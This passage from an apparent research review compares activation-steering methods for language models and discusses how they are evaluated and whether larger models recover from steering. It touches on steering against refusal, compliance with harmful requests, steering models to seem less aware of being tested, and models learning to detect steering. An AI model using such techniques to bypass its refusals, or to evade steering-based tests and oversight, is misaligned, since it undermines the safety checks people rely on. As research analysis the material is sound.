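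Fixed vectors did worse as the task became harder. The more flexible edits did worse only when data were scarce, but fixed vectors then usually outperformed them at every level of difficulty. This fits the trade-off that clustering and learned maps face with small contrast sets. However, the artificial task had no continuous features. It also had no more features than dimensions, whereas many researchers believe that language models have more.

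AxBench, the 2025 benchmark used to test MetaSteer, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

AxBench's overall score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept in broken text. A commenter on the 2026 blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* said that adding vectors worked no better on AxBench than a well-designed prompt. Some newer methods, including MetaSteer, do beat prompting on AxBench, but it doesn't measure maths, knowledge or safety.

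*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 72 contrast pairs for each of 500 concepts. It combines eleven measures of side effects into one average. Steering could express the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model, but only with more side effects on this average.

The table shows part of their results for 50 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Changes are in points on AxBench's 0-to-2 scales. The last column gives the share of the overall gain that remained with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. PSR learns a vector and a gate that varies the vector's strength from token to token. FLAS learns a flow that depends on a description of the concept.

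| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 82% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Methods trained on the model's text generally did better than those computed directly from activations. The number of steered layers also had a large effect, as the two versions of PSR show.

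Some non-linear and selective methods gained little. AUSteer, which adjusts selected coordinates, and ODESteer, which follows a flow, were among ten methods that raised the overall score by less than 0.1, while the difference in means raised it by more. But Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, to match earlier studies of three of the methods. The other methods might have done better at a different layer. The comparison also leaves out cluster vectors, CAST and LEACE.

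Combining steering with a prompt may work better than either alone. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used the difference in means to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries by 13 models. Steering gave stronger control than prompting on small models and about equal control on larger ones, but high strengths led to repetition and invented facts. A prompt combined with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and text quality. A gate that stopped steering on tokens already beyond the mean of the positive examples reduced the damage but also weakened the steering effect.

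### The methods side by side

No study compares all the main methods under the same conditions. The table therefore summarises their requirements and typical failures, not their rank.

| Method | Labelled data | Settings to tune | Work per token | What it protects | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vector | Contrast set, often about 150 pairs | Layer, strength | One addition | Nothing | Wrong direction on some inputs |
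| IDEEA | Larger contrast set | Clusters, heads, strength | Distance to each centroid | Nothing specific | Noisy vectors, jumps at borders |
| CHaRS | Larger contrast set | Clusters, smoothing, bandwidth, strength | One weight per cluster | Nothing specific | Acts like a single vector if the kernel is wide |
| CAST | Contrast set, target and other prompts | Layers, threshold, its direction, strength | One addition, after one check per prompt | Prompts that leave the gate closed | Misfires on unfamiliar subjects |
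| DSAS | Source, target and control texts | Strength | One dot product per layer, plus the edit | Text unlike the source texts | Half strength everywhere if the probe is uninformative |
| AlphaSteer | Harmless and malicious prompts | Layers, strength, eigenvalue cut-off | One dot product and one addition | Prompts like the harmless examples | Pushes unfamiliar harmless prompts |
| LEACE | Concept labels on a large sample | Layers | One dot product and one addition | As much of the activation as linear erasure allows | Non-linear traces, little change in behaviour |
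| MidSteer | Two concepts and a large general sample | Layers, strength | None once merged into the weights | Unrelated subjects | Little effect at its theoretical strength |
| Curveball | Contrast set of 1,500 to 2,000 activations | Kernel, components, inverse, strength | Comparison with every stored activation | Closeness to stored activations | Weak effect with few examples |
| K-Steering | Examples of every attribute | Layer, step size, number of steps | One small network and its gradient | Nothing specific | Changes the classifier's score more than the text |
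| COAST | Contrast set, plus unlabelled text | Angle, step size, number of steps | Several matrix products, 0.9% to 4% slower overall | Directions with large activations | Little gain over plain rotation |
| SKOP | Contrast set, plus ordinary tasks | Strength, two thresholds, share of heads | One addition per head | Attention to focus tokens | Slightly weaker steering |

The last two methods could be combined with a gate, because they are designed to reduce the damage from steering on the inputs the gate selects. CHaRS did not reduce that damage when steering against refusal.

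### Faults in the evaluations

Many studies choose the steering strength using the same questions on which they report results. Yang and colleagues do this for each method's main setting and acknowledge that it may make the results optimistic. For example, with 100 yes-or-no questions and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the best of ten equally good settings would score about 8 points too high on average if their errors were independent. The real bias is smaller because settings tested on the same questions share some of their error, but methods with more settings to tune still benefit more.

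Luo and colleagues chose the strength with the largest effect, so their results show little about how well a method performs when its side effects are tolerable. The DSAS tests handled this better by limiting side effects.

Automatic judges that check only for truth count refusals as successes, which is why the main TruthfulQA score also counts informativeness. Searching for key phrases, as the CAST tests did, is even less reliable. Mishra and colleagues also matched phrases, and by their count, Qwen 2.5 0.5B complied with 56% of harmful requests without any attack. A method that counts every answer without a standard refusal as compliance also counts broken text as a successful attack.

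Weak baselines can make a complicated method look necessary, as the simpler baselines for COAST and CHaRS showed. A convincing test would compare the new method with a well-written prompt, a single vector at a carefully chosen strength, and the simplest version of the method itself. A test of a gate would also include a gate that opens equally often but at random.

Most of the comparisons use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that their rankings would hold on much larger ones.

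### Resistance in larger models

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering with a single vector may fail on more capable models because they will get better at noticing when their text has gone off course. Weak steering would then have no lasting effect, while strong steering would still make the text incoherent. If the range between these strengths keeps shrinking, eventually no strength will work. This would matter for safety tests in which researchers steer a model to make it less aware of being tested.

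The post's own informal test used a vector from "hawk" to "owl" to try to make Gemma 3 models call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two further questions on the three smallest models showed the same trend. The author suspects that false facts are particularly hard to induce because larger models recall facts in more layers. Commenters objected that the test used only the simplest method and recommended steering more layers.

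McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that models can recover from steering in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, such as body positions in an answer about probability. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wrote a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. It restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved its answer in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved theirs in under 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering.

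The recovery rate is low, but a prompt can raise it. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, the share of improved answers rose to 14.8%. These figures include only corrections that the model announced, so they may miss others. The researchers also can't tell whether the difference between models comes from size, architecture or training.

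Llama 3.3 70B seems to respond more to off-topic text than to the steering itself. When given an off-topic beginning without steering, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. With steering, it tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time, so steering made recovery harder. After a correction, the model stayed on topic more than the preceding on-topic text could fully explain, which suggests some resistance to steering beyond the effect of reading its own output.

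Models can also learn to directly detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training models to do this using vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths. But a model that detects steering does not necessarily resist it.

Tests by Braun and colleagues on summaries suggest the opposite. Among models with up to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones responded more strongly to steering and lost less quality. Toxicity was the exception, since steering alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that badly damaged the text. Safety training had probably taught the models to avoid toxic output.

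Resistance to steering may therefore depend on the target as well as on the model's size. Changing a summary's tone conflicts with little that the model has learned, while a false fact conflicts with its knowledge, an irrelevant topic with the prompt, and toxic text with its training. The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters, and the model that recovered most often dates from December 2024, so the studies don't show how today's most capable models respond. The studies also tested mainly fixed vectors, so it is unknown whether a more precise edit would be harder to resist.
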